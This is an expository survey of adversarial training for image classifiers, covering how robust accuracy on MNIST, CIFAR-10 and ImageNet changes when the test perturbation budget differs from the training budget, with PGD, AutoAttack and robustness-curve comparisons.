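# Adversarial robustness across perturbation budgets: how training at one epsilon carries over to smaller and larger ones

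## Perturbation budgets and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier give the wrong answer. With images, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. A network that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it once every pixel has shifted by two or three percent of its range. In adversarial training, one of the few defences that have held up against later attacks, the network learns from images altered in this way. The maximum size of these alterations, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon), must be chosen before training, but attackers can exceed it. Researchers have studied how well a network trained at one budget classifies images with smaller and larger alterations, and how much accuracy it loses on unaltered images. They have mostly studied image classifiers, especially on three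 datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

### Norms and customary budgets

A perturbation budget ε is a maximum distance, so it depends on how distance is measured. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. An image x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the classifier gives it the correct label c. An adversarial example is another such list, z, that lies within distance ε of x and gets a label other than c.

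The distance is almost always an L-p norm of the change δ = z − x. The L∞ (L-infinity) norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The points within ε of x form the L-p ball around x. The norm and the budget together make up the threat model, though Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, also include the attacker's goals and knowledge. Most experiments on budgets assume an attacker who wants any wrong label and knows everything about the network, including its weights.

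If an attacker changes a three-pixel image from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.53, 0.17, 0.81), the perturbation is (0.03, −0.03, 0.01). Its L∞ norm is 0.03, within a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). Its L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.0001), or about 0.044.

A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers. An attacker who shifts every one of them by 8/255 stays within an L∞ budget of 8/255, but the change has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the customary L2 budget of 128/255. That L2 budget, however, lets the attacker move a single number by about half its range, sixteen times as far as the L∞ budget permits. Neither ball contains the other, so budgets can be compared as smaller or larger only within one norm.

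The usual budgets have changed little since *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which trained models at an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (written there as 8, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale). *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) used 8/255 in L∞ and 128/255 in L2 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the usual L∞ budget is 4/255, but the L2 budget is less settled. Croce and Hein tested ImageNet models at an L2 budget of 3, about ten times the 76/255 used in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020).

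MNIST allows a much larger budget than CIFAR-10 because its images are simpler. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a digit under L∞ noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. The L∞ budget must stay below 0.5, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image uniform grey and no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues therefore dismissed an earlier report of 70 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.7, concluding that the attack used in that test must have been weak.

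### Robust accuracy as a function of the budget

Write f(x) for the label that a model gives to input x, and y for the true label. The model's robust accuracy at budget ε is

$$A_f(\varepsilon) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\, f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\right].$$

An input counts as an error if the model misclassifies it under any perturbation in the ball. At ε = 0 no perturbation is allowed, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

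For a fixed model, robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. The ball of radius 2/255 around an input sits inside the ball of radius 8/255, so a model that is correct everywhere in the larger ball is also correct everywhere in the smaller one. Every input that counts as robust at 8/255 therefore also counts at 2/255.

The same fact can be stated in terms of margins, where an input's margin is its distance to the nearest point that the model classifies differently. A_f(ε) is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly with a margin greater than ε. Suppose a model misclassifies one of five inputs and has margins of 1, 3, 6 and 12 (in units of 1/255) on the other four. Its accuracy is 80 percent on clean inputs, 60 percent at 2/255, 40 percent at 4/255 and 20 percent at 8/255. The model's robustness curve plots these values against ε. Because the balls are nested, Carlini and colleagues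 consider an attack faulty if it succeeds less often when its budget increases.

A model trained at a large budget can be less robust to small attacks than one trained at a small budget. Nesting guarantees only that a given model scores at least as well under small attacks as under larger ones, not that it outscores a different model. Suppose model A, trained at 2/255, classifies 90 percent of inputs correctly with a margin of 3/255 on each, while model B, trained at 8/255, classifies only 60 percent correctly but with a margin of 10/255 on each. Under attacks of 8/255, B scores 60 percent and A scores zero. Under attacks of 2/255, B still scores 60 percent, but A scores 90. The geometry allows a model to gain wide margins on some inputs by misclassifying others even without an attack.

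### Training against a budget

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a problem with two opposed parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss, which grows as the network's output gets further from the true label. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss. The trainer solves the outer minimisation by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. The budget appears only in the inner maximisation.

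The formula also shows what to expect when training and test budgets differ. Let ρ₂ and ρ₈ be the objective at 2/255 and 8/255, and let θ₂ and θ₈ be the weights that minimise each. Then ρ₂(θ₂) ≤ ρ₂(θ₈) ≤ ρ₈(θ₈). The first inequality holds because θ₂ minimises ρ₂, and the second follows again from nesting. With perfect optimisation, and loss measured on the training distribution, no model could beat the one trained at the test budget. Real training uses a finite sample, solves the inner problem only approximately, and minimises a smooth loss instead of the error rate. The matched model can therefore do worse than another model in practice, and how often this happens is an empirical question.

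Finding the exact inner maximum is NP-hard, as Gowal and colleagues note, so trainers approximate it. For an L∞ budget, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs the least computation. It takes a single step, moving every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps.

1. Pick a random starting perturbation δ inside the ball.
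2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ. Its sign shows, pixel by pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss.
3. Move each entry of δ by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project back into the ball: reset any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε, and keep the pixels themselves between 0 and 1.
5. Go back to step 2 until K steps are complete.

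With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, an entry of δ at 7/255 with a positive gradient moves to 9/255, and the projection returns it to 8/255. For an L2 budget, the step is the gradient rescaled to length α, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. After K steps, the trainer updates the weights on x + δ instead of x. Each step requires a new gradient, so training with K steps takes roughly K times as much computation as ordinary training.

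An attack's step size and number of steps need to suit the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 for their CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and 40 steps of 0.01 for their MNIST budget of 0.3. Seven steps of 2/255 can shift a pixel by at most 14/255, which is more than enough for a budget of 8/255. At 32/255, however, an attack that started near the centre of the ball would never reach its edge. If an experimenter raises ε without changing the step settings, the model may appear robust only because the attack is weak.

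The budget is not the only setting that moves a model between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a loss called TRADES, which they derived by splitting robust error into clean error and a remainder. In the form that Gowal and colleagues give, it is

$$L_{\text{xent}}(f(x),\, y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big),$$

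where f(x) now stands for the network's predicted probabilities. The left-hand term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The right-hand term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, and penalises any change in the prediction within the ball, whether or not the prediction was correct. The weight β sets the price of such a change.

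Zhang and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10 while holding ε at 0.031. At β = 0.1, their network had 91.31 percent clean accuracy and 26.53 percent robust accuracy. At β = 5, the figures were 81.72 and 50.64 percent. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, the same change in β lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by about four and a half points. They attributed the difference to MNIST being an easier task. Two models with the same training budget can thus behave very differently, so a comparison across budgets isolates the effect of the budget only if β, or its equivalent in another method, stays fixed.

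### What an attack can and cannot measure

Computing A_f(ε) exactly would require checking every point in the ball, which is infeasible for all but small networks, so experimenters run attacks instead. An attack that finds a misclassified point in the ball proves that the model is not robust at that input. When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

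Croce and Hein showed how loose the bound can be when they assembled AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks, and ran it on 49 published (non-randomised) models. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one model, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, starting from 2ε. They maximise different losses because the gradient of cross-entropy can round to zero when a network is extremely confident, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. The third attack, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. The fourth, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

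AutoAttack counts an input as lost if any of its four attacks succeeds. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, the attacks individually left 39.99, 32.34, 79.28 and 20.44 percent accuracy, but together they left 18.50 percent because they succeeded on partly different images. AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists the best known accuracy for each model beside its AutoAttack figure.

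A proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, to go with the upper bound from an attack. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests kept 93.96 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3, and its developers had verified a lower bound of 93.32 percent. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. Few models have bounds nearly this close together.

FAB is a minimum-norm attack, a type well suited to studying budgets. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD tests each input at only one ε, so it must be rerun for every point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each input, which is an upper bound on that input's margin, and sorting these distances gives the whole curve from one run. Some papers reduce the distances to a mean or median, which hides how robustness varies with ε. If misclassified inputs count as distance zero, the hypothetical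 model B above has a mean of 6/255 and model A a mean of 2.7/255, although A is far better against every attack smaller than 3/255.

### Three meanings of "overfitting to a budget"

Researchers who write that a model has overfitted to its budget may be making any of three claims, and each calls for different evidence.

A model's accuracy can fall steeply just past its training budget, as it does shortly after 0.3 in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST curve. A single curve is enough to show this. The steep fall may not be a defect, because every L∞ curve has to come down to guessing level by 0.5, so a model that is still accurate at 0.3 has little room to fall gently.

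Another claim is that two models swap rank when the test budget changes, as A and B do at 3/255. Supporting this claim requires a curve for each model, and the training budget may not be the cause of the swap. Zhang and colleagues' networks with β = 0.1 and β = 5 also swap rank between test budgets of 0 and 0.031, although both were trained at 0.031.

The remaining claim is that the model is less accurate at some test budget than a model trained at that budget. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) mean this when they say robust models overfit to a specific attack budget. Against attacks of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, their smaller network reached 75.82 percent accuracy when trained at 8/255 and 79.28 percent when trained at 2/255. A model can be less accurate than these matched models at many budgets even if its own accuracy falls without a sudden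 drop as the test budget grows.

Two other failures, also called overfitting, can appear even when the training and test budgets are equal. One is robust overfitting, which develops over the course of training. Rice and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and saw its robust test accuracy peak at 56.8 percent shortly after they first cut the learning rate, then fall to 48.6 percent by the end, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. A model saved at the end of training may therefore have low robust accuracy because of robust overfitting rather than a mismatch of budgets.

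*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to a sudden collapse in robustness during single-step training. Its plainest FGSM-trained network had 85.18 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.00 percent accuracy against PGD at 8/255, the budget it was trained on. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the problem as overfitting to the weak training attack rather than to the training data. In the run it plots, accuracy against PGD plunges around the thirteenth epoch just as accuracy against FGSM jumps, so testing only with FGSM would make the collapse look like an improvement.

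## Accuracy curves of single trained models

Mądry and colleagues attacked their two trained networks with PGD at budgets below and above the training budget. The MNIST network, trained at an L∞ budget of 0.3, stayed accurate up to 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets. They reported no such drop for the CIFAR-10 network, trained at 8/255.

### A cliff on MNIST, a slope on CIFAR-10

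Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, measured how steep the MNIST drop is. They ran many attacks on the network that Mądry's group had released and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The network's accuracy was 98.8 percent on clean digits, 88 percent at a budget of 0.3, and 50 percent at about 0.34. It lost 11 points over the first 0.3 of budget and 38 over the next 0.04.

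The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 87.3 percent on clean images to 45.8 percent under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, its training budget. It lost an average of about five points for every 1/255, so its accuracy curve has no plateau before the training budget.

Below the training budget, Mądry and colleagues found accuracy equal to or better than at the budget itself. This must hold for any model, because every perturbation allowed at a smaller budget is also allowed at a larger one, so only the height of the curve is informative. On clean images, the robust MNIST network was 0.4 points less accurate than the same network with ordinary training (98.8 against 99.2 percent). On CIFAR-10, the gap was 7.9 points (87.3 against 95.2 percent).

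A curve can also start low and fall slowly. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, trained a small CIFAR-10 network with PGD at a budget of 0.3, nearly ten times the customary 8/255. Its accuracy was 56 percent on clean images and about 40 percent at 8/255, a loss of about 16 points, compared with 41 for Mądry's network. The large training budget may not be the only reason for the low clean accuracy, since the network had 1.5 percent as many parameters as Mądry's and was trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

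### Thresholds in the first layer

The MNIST network owes some of its robustness to a simple trick, which Mądry and colleagues found when they inspected its weights. Only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer did anything, and each of those three had a single non-zero weight. An ordinary filter combines a patch of neighbouring pixels, whereas a filter with one weight only rescales the image. The network then subtracts a constant and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a pixel of brightness x, the result is

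$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta) = \max(0,\ \alpha x - \beta).$$

Every pixel darker than β/α therefore produces zero, and a perturbation that keeps it below that threshold has no effect on the rest of the network. The two networks that Mądry's group released were trained from different random weights but arrived at nearly the same solution. Galloway and colleagues listed the three values of α as 1.34, 0.86 and 0.60 in one network, and 1.26, 0.80 and 0.52 in the other.

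With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.32, the filter outputs max(0, x − 0.32). A background pixel in MNIST is black (x = 0), so its clean output is 0. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise the pixel to 0.3, but the output is still 0. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can raise it to 0.4, and the output becomes 0.08.

This filter does not protect white pixels. Lowering one from 1 to 0.7 changes the output from 0.68 to 0.38. But the network has several thresholds, and a later layer can subtract one filter's output from another's. With a further threshold at 0.68, the difference ReLU(x − 0.32) − ReLU(x − 0.68) is flat at both ends of the brightness range:

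| Budget | Black pixel raised to | Difference | White pixel lowered to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

The thresholds remove the effect of perturbations up to 0.3, but at 0.5 an attacker can make black and white pixels identical. Most of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image are black, and these all cross the threshold at the same budget, which would make accuracy fall suddenly instead of gradually. This explanation is an inference, because Mądry's group described the thresholds to explain why the network was robust and did not test whether moving them would also move the drop in accuracy.

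Thresholds alone do not make a network robust either. Mądry and colleagues built the features they had found into networks by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled those networks on every test image. Schott and colleagues did better with a cruder version, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing it to an ordinary network, in training and in testing. This network reached 64 percent accuracy at 0.3, short of the 88 percent from adversarial training, but it too fell to 50 percent at about 0.34. Rounding protects pure black and pure white pixels against changes of up to 0.5, but a grey pixel of 0.3 at the edge of a pen stroke flips after a change of only 0.2.

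Colour photographs contain a full range of brightness values, so a threshold that erased changes to a CIFAR-10 image would also erase much of the picture. That may be why the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy curve has no plateau.

### Attacks just outside the threat model

If the first layer works by thresholds, brightening the whole image should be an effective attack once the change is large enough. Galloway and colleagues tried this on one of Mądry's released MNIST networks. They added or subtracted the same constant at every pixel and clipped the results to the range from 0 to 1. An offset of size c has an L∞ norm of at most c. It is one of the simplest perturbations in the ball, and finding it requires no gradients. They also tested offsets above 0.3, after switching off the check in the public test script that rejects them.

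The network behaved reasonably well within its threat model. Over the wider range, it was more sensitive to the offset than an undefended network, although people can easily read a digit on a grey background. The one-weight filters may also explain this result, because they cannot cancel an equal brightening of every pixel in a patch, as a filter whose weights sum to zero does.

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) concluded more broadly in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that, after "slightly extending the threat model", Mądry's defence did worse on MNIST than an equivalent undefended network. They cited three weaknesses: the constant offset, rotating the image by 20 degrees before the attack, and flipping five pixels. The last two are not larger budgets in the same norm. A rotation can change many pixels from black to white, and a flipped pixel changes by up to 1. Only the offset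 experiment is relevant to larger ε, and it covers one kind of perturbation on one dataset.

Schott and colleagues counted how many pixels an attacker must change, with no limit on the size of each change, and their results support the claim about flipped pixels. The median was four for Mądry's network and nine for an ordinary one. In the L2 norm, Mądry's network was only slightly better, with a median distance of 1.4 against 1.1 for the ordinary one.

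The L2 curve also depends heavily on the attack used to measure it. Mądry's group had measured the same network with PGD and found good accuracy even at an L2 budget of 4.5. Schott's group got a similar result with a gradient-based attack, which left 88 percent accuracy at a budget of 1.5. At that same budget, the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions and no gradients, left 37 percent. Thresholds are a plausible cause of the difference, because a pixel that produces zero before and after a small change gives a gradient attack no direction to follow. The L∞ cliff depends less on the choice of attack. At 0.3, Schott's full set of attacks left 88 percent accuracy, and Mądry's strongest PGD attack had left 89.3 percent.

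### Rankings that change with the budget

On MNIST, a shift of 0.05 in the test budget is enough to change which defence looks best. Schott and colleagues proposed a classifier that learns a separate generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. A version that also rounds the pixels reached 77 percent accuracy at 0.3, eleven points below Mądry's network. But at 0.35 it was far ahead, and its accuracy did not fall to 50 percent until 0.44. Schott and colleagues called the lead of Mądry's network at 0.3 an artefact of the threshold, since that network had been trained for that exact value. They acknowledged that their own classifier may have had an advantage because its design prevents attackers from computing gradients directly, so they wrote an attack specifically for it.

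Most papers of the period reported results at too few budgets to reveal such a reversal. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a handful, and only five for a wide range. Three of those last five studied randomised smoothing, which yields a guaranteed radius for each input and so produces a curve as a by-product.

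They then tested published CIFAR-10 networks with L∞ attacks. The table gives robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassified either before or after the attack, so lower is better.

| Training method | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust loss (KW) | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
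| Margin regularisation with adversarial training (MMR + AT) | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Margin regularisation for several norms (MMR-UNIV) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255 and the highest of the four robust methods at 8/255, though only by one percentage point. Compared with KW, its error is five points lower at 1/255, but eleven points higher at 4/255 and nineteen points higher at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range researchers usually use for CIFAR-10. The networks differ in training method, so the table does not show how much of this reversal comes from the training budget.

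Testing at two or three budgets instead of one does not remove the problem. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two lists of budgets with none in common, someone can construct a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every budget on the first list and the other has the lower error at every budget on the second. As an invented example, suppose the first list is 1 and 4 and the second is 2 and 8 (in units of 1/255). At budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8, classifier F has robust errors of 10, 40, 50 and 80 percent, and classifier G has 20, 30, 60 and 70 percent. F is better at 1 and 4 and G at 2 and 8, so an experimenter who tested only 1 and 4 would conclude that F was better throughout. These errors are possible because neither classifier's error falls as the budget grows, which is the only constraint that nesting imposes, and a suitable arrangement of margins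 can produce each set.

The proof shows that accuracy curves can cross, but not how often they do. The CIFAR-10 table is better evidence that they cross for real networks at perturbation budgets people use.

### Slopes that change at the training budget

Risse and colleagues also looked for signs of the training budget in the shape of individual curves, using networks trained with MMR + AT on several datasets. The curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) changed slope at about 0.1, the training budget. The researchers said this could be a sign of overfitting to the threat model. Training may push the decision boundary just far enough that it lies slightly more than the budget away from most inputs, which gives low robust error at that budget and little protection past it.

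In one respect, this bend at 0.1 is better evidence than the cliff in Mądry's MNIST curve. Every L∞ curve must fall to guessing level by 0.5, and the cliff comes close to that point. Since 0.1 is only a fifth of the way to 0.5, that limit does not force a bend there.

The bend still has more than one possible cause. MMR + AT rewards wide margins during training, and may concentrate margins near a target distance, unlike plain adversarial training. Risse's group did not mention a comparable bend in the curves for CIFAR-10 or a set of German traffic signs, which came from networks trained by the same method. Testing whether the training budget causes the bend would require training the same network at, say, 0.05 and 0.2 and checking whether the bend moves with the budget.

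That experiment needs several trained networks, because a curve describes only the network that produced it. Madry's MNIST curve shows 50 percent accuracy at 0.34, but the same architecture trained at 0.35 might have done better there, or might have failed to train at all. Low accuracy at some budget could also come from a mismatch of budgets, robust overfitting late in training, or a network too small for the task, and a single curve doesn't show which. Some later training methods give each example its own budget, partly to make the sharp drop in accuracy more gradual, and evaluating them also requires comparing networks.

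### Drawing the whole curve at once

Carlini and colleagues advised researchers in 2019 to plot accuracy against the perturbation budget. Minimum-norm attacks such as FAB make this practical because they search for the smallest perturbation that changes each prediction, so one run gives the whole curve.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, converted one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD into an attack of this type. The new attack keeps a separate radius for each image and adjusts it during the search.

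1. Estimate how far away the decision boundary is from the network's output and gradient, and start with a ball of about that radius.
2. Take a PGD step and project back into the ball.
3. If the new point fools the network, record it if it is the closest so far, and shrink the ball towards its distance. If it does not, enlarge the ball.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller adjustments, returning from time to time to the best point found and halving the step size.

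These distances are only upper bounds on the true margins, so a weak attack makes the cliff appear at too large an epsilon. Using FGSM alone, Schott and colleagues would have put the 50 percent point for Mądry's MNIST network at 0.45 instead of 0.34.

Combining attacks reduces this error. If three attacks find perturbations of 9/255, 7/255 and 12/255 for the same image, the ensemble keeps the smallest, 7/255. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built such ensembles for L∞, L2 and two other norms, with versions that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They chose the attacks and the number of queries for each by repeatedly adding whatever lowered the curves most per extra query. They made these choices using 17 robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and held back another 13 for testing.

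For comparison, AutoAttack was run at about ten budgets per network and the points were joined into a curve. Over the whole curve, the largest ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks in L2 and 10 of the 13 in L∞. At the single standard L∞ budget, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 and was weaker by 0.2 points on average. Its main advantage in L∞ is therefore that it gives the rest of the curve for a predictable number of queries, whereas AutoAttack used up to 6,691 queries per image for a single point.

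The ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles may overestimate the robustness of defences that hide or distort gradients. The Boundary Attack exposed this weakness in Mądry's L2 curve.

### Leaderboards at one budget

Public rankings do not yet use accuracy curves. According to Scionis and colleagues, RobustBench, as of July 2026, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one fixed budget for each norm, set to the customary value for each dataset.

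When the AutoAttack ranking of 30 networks was recomputed at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 networks in L2 on CIFAR-10 moved at least five places somewhere in the range. In L∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two. Only one pair of networks in L∞ was found to change order solely above the standard budget. Much of the movement in L∞ probably happens below that budget, where clean accuracy matters more.

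The exceptional pair shows that the ranking of two networks at one budget can reverse at another. At 4/255 on ImageNet, one network had 54.1 percent robust accuracy and the other had 45.3 percent, but the second was more accurate at larger budgets. A similar reversal occurred with L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10. At the standard budget of 0.5, a network trained against L∞ attacks had 70.3 percent robust accuracy, compared with 58.9 percent for one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, but it fell behind as the budget grew.

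As an alternative, Scionis and colleagues rank networks by the area under the whole curve. They divide this area by that of a hypothetical best defence, which is assigned, for each image, the largest distance that any network in the pool achieved. The two ImageNet networks then score almost the same, at 75.0 and 74.1 percent, and the two CIFAR-10 networks swap ranks, at 59.5 and 60.4 percent.

This score removes the need to choose a budget, but it gives every budget equal weight, including those that no attacker is likely to use. The area under a robustness curve equals the mean distance, so this score would rank the hypothetical model B above A, as the mean did, even though A does better against small attacks. Scionis and colleagues therefore advise anyone choosing between two defences to consider which part of the curve matters for the intended use.

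## Models trained at one budget and tested at others

Researchers compare training budgets by training copies of one network at different budgets and attacking each copy at every budget. Hou and Liu did this with L∞ budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. They started from the view that a model is robust to the threat used in its training and much less robust to others, citing *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). Their results support this mainly for networks trained at a small budget, which do badly against large attacks. Networks trained at a large budget lose much less against small attacks.

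### A grid of training and test budgets

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11 million parameters. The attack is PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20). Each row gives five points on one trained network's robustness curve. Each column compares the five networks under the same attack, with the matched network in bold.

| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
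|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **95.09** | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | **86.80** | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | **79.28** | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | **65.51** | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | **43.10** |

Training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by only two points and raises accuracy against attacks of 1/255 by 29 points. Against attacks of 8/255, this network reaches 20.50 percent, less than half the 43.10 percent of the network trained at 8/255. Compared with networks trained at the tested budget, the network trained at 8/255 scores 11 points lower on clean data, 6.5 points lower at 1/255 and 3.5 points lower at 2/255. At 4/255 it does no worse, scoring 65.71 percent against 65.51 percent for the network trained at that budget.

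In every pair of rows, the network trained at the smaller budget loses more when tested at the other network's budget. Compared with the network trained at the test budget, the one trained at 1/255 loses 22.6 points at 8/255, whereas the one trained at 8/255 loses 6.5 points at 1/255. The network trained at 2/255 loses 4.1 points at 4/255, and the one trained at 4/255 loses 0.7 points at 2/255. Hou and Liu made five more grids of this kind, with other datasets and a larger network, and the same holds for all ten pairs in each grid.

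This is probably mostly because an 8/255 budget includes every smaller perturbation, so an input made safe at 8/255 is also safe from smaller attacks. Training at 1/255 does nothing to move the decision boundary more than 1/255 away from an input, so any protection against larger attacks is incidental.

Hou and Liu also attacked the same networks at budgets that none of them had trained on. At 5/255, the network trained at 8/255 scored 60.05 percent and the one trained at 4/255 scored 58.19 percent, so choosing the network with the nearest training budget would have been a mistake. At 7/255, the network trained at 8/255 led by 5.4 points.

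Training at 4/255 is the safest choice in this table for a defender who does not know how large the attacks will be. The network trained at that budget is never more than 6.6 points below the best network in any column, while the one trained at 8/255 is up to 11 points below and the one trained at 1/255 up to 22.6. The 4/255 network also has the highest average over the five columns, 70.62 percent, although that average favours small training budgets because three of the five test budgets are 2/255 or less.

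A defender who can estimate how often attacks will come may choose a different training budget. Suppose that some inputs carry an attack of 8/255 and the rest are clean. Training at 8/255 instead of 1/255 lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 9.0 points and raises it on attacked inputs by 22.6, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 29 percent of inputs are attacked.

### Exceptions to the diagonal

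Hou and Liu describe their results as "diagonal dominance", meaning that the matched network is nearly always the best in its column. It is the best in 24 of the 30 columns across their six grids. The grids cover three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images the same size as CIFAR-10's, in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, in 200 classes). For each dataset, they trained ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10, which has about three times as many parameters.

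Twelve of those columns give little evidence about whether training above the test budget improves accuracy. At 8/255, no network in the grid was trained at a larger budget, so the matched network was compared only with networks trained at smaller ones. On clean images, the matched network is the one with ordinary training, and it has the highest accuracy in all six grids. In the other 18 columns, the matched network loses six times, always to the network trained at the next larger budget.

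| Dataset and network | Test budget | Matched network | Next training budget up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 65.51 | 65.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 34.30 | 35.20 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 1/255 | 61.34 | 61.99 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 2/255 | 51.73 | 53.32 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 1/255 | 59.79 | 60.56 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 2/255 | 54.41 | 54.76 |

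Some of these differences may be due to chance. Hou and Liu give one figure per cell and no spread over repeated training runs. When Gowal and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network ten times, its robust accuracy varied by about 0.23 points. By that measure, a gap of 0.20 points could be chance, while one of 1.59 points is probably real.

All six exceptions point the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The network trained one step up is usually within about a point of the matched one, and the network trained one step down is usually several points behind, so random variation would mostly produce exceptions in the upward direction. The six grids do show that training one step too high lowers accuracy very little at these budgets.

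### How the choice of attack changes the grid

Weak attacks understate how much robustness a network loses when it is trained at too small a budget. Hou and Liu tested their CIFAR-10 networks with PGD, AutoAttack and the weaker, single-step FGSM. Against FGSM at 8/255, the ResNet-18 trained at 1/255 kept 45.27 percent accuracy, about seven points less than the one trained at 8/255. The gap was 22.6 points under PGD-20 and 24.2 under AutoAttack, which reduced the accuracy of the network trained at 1/255 to 7.12 percent.

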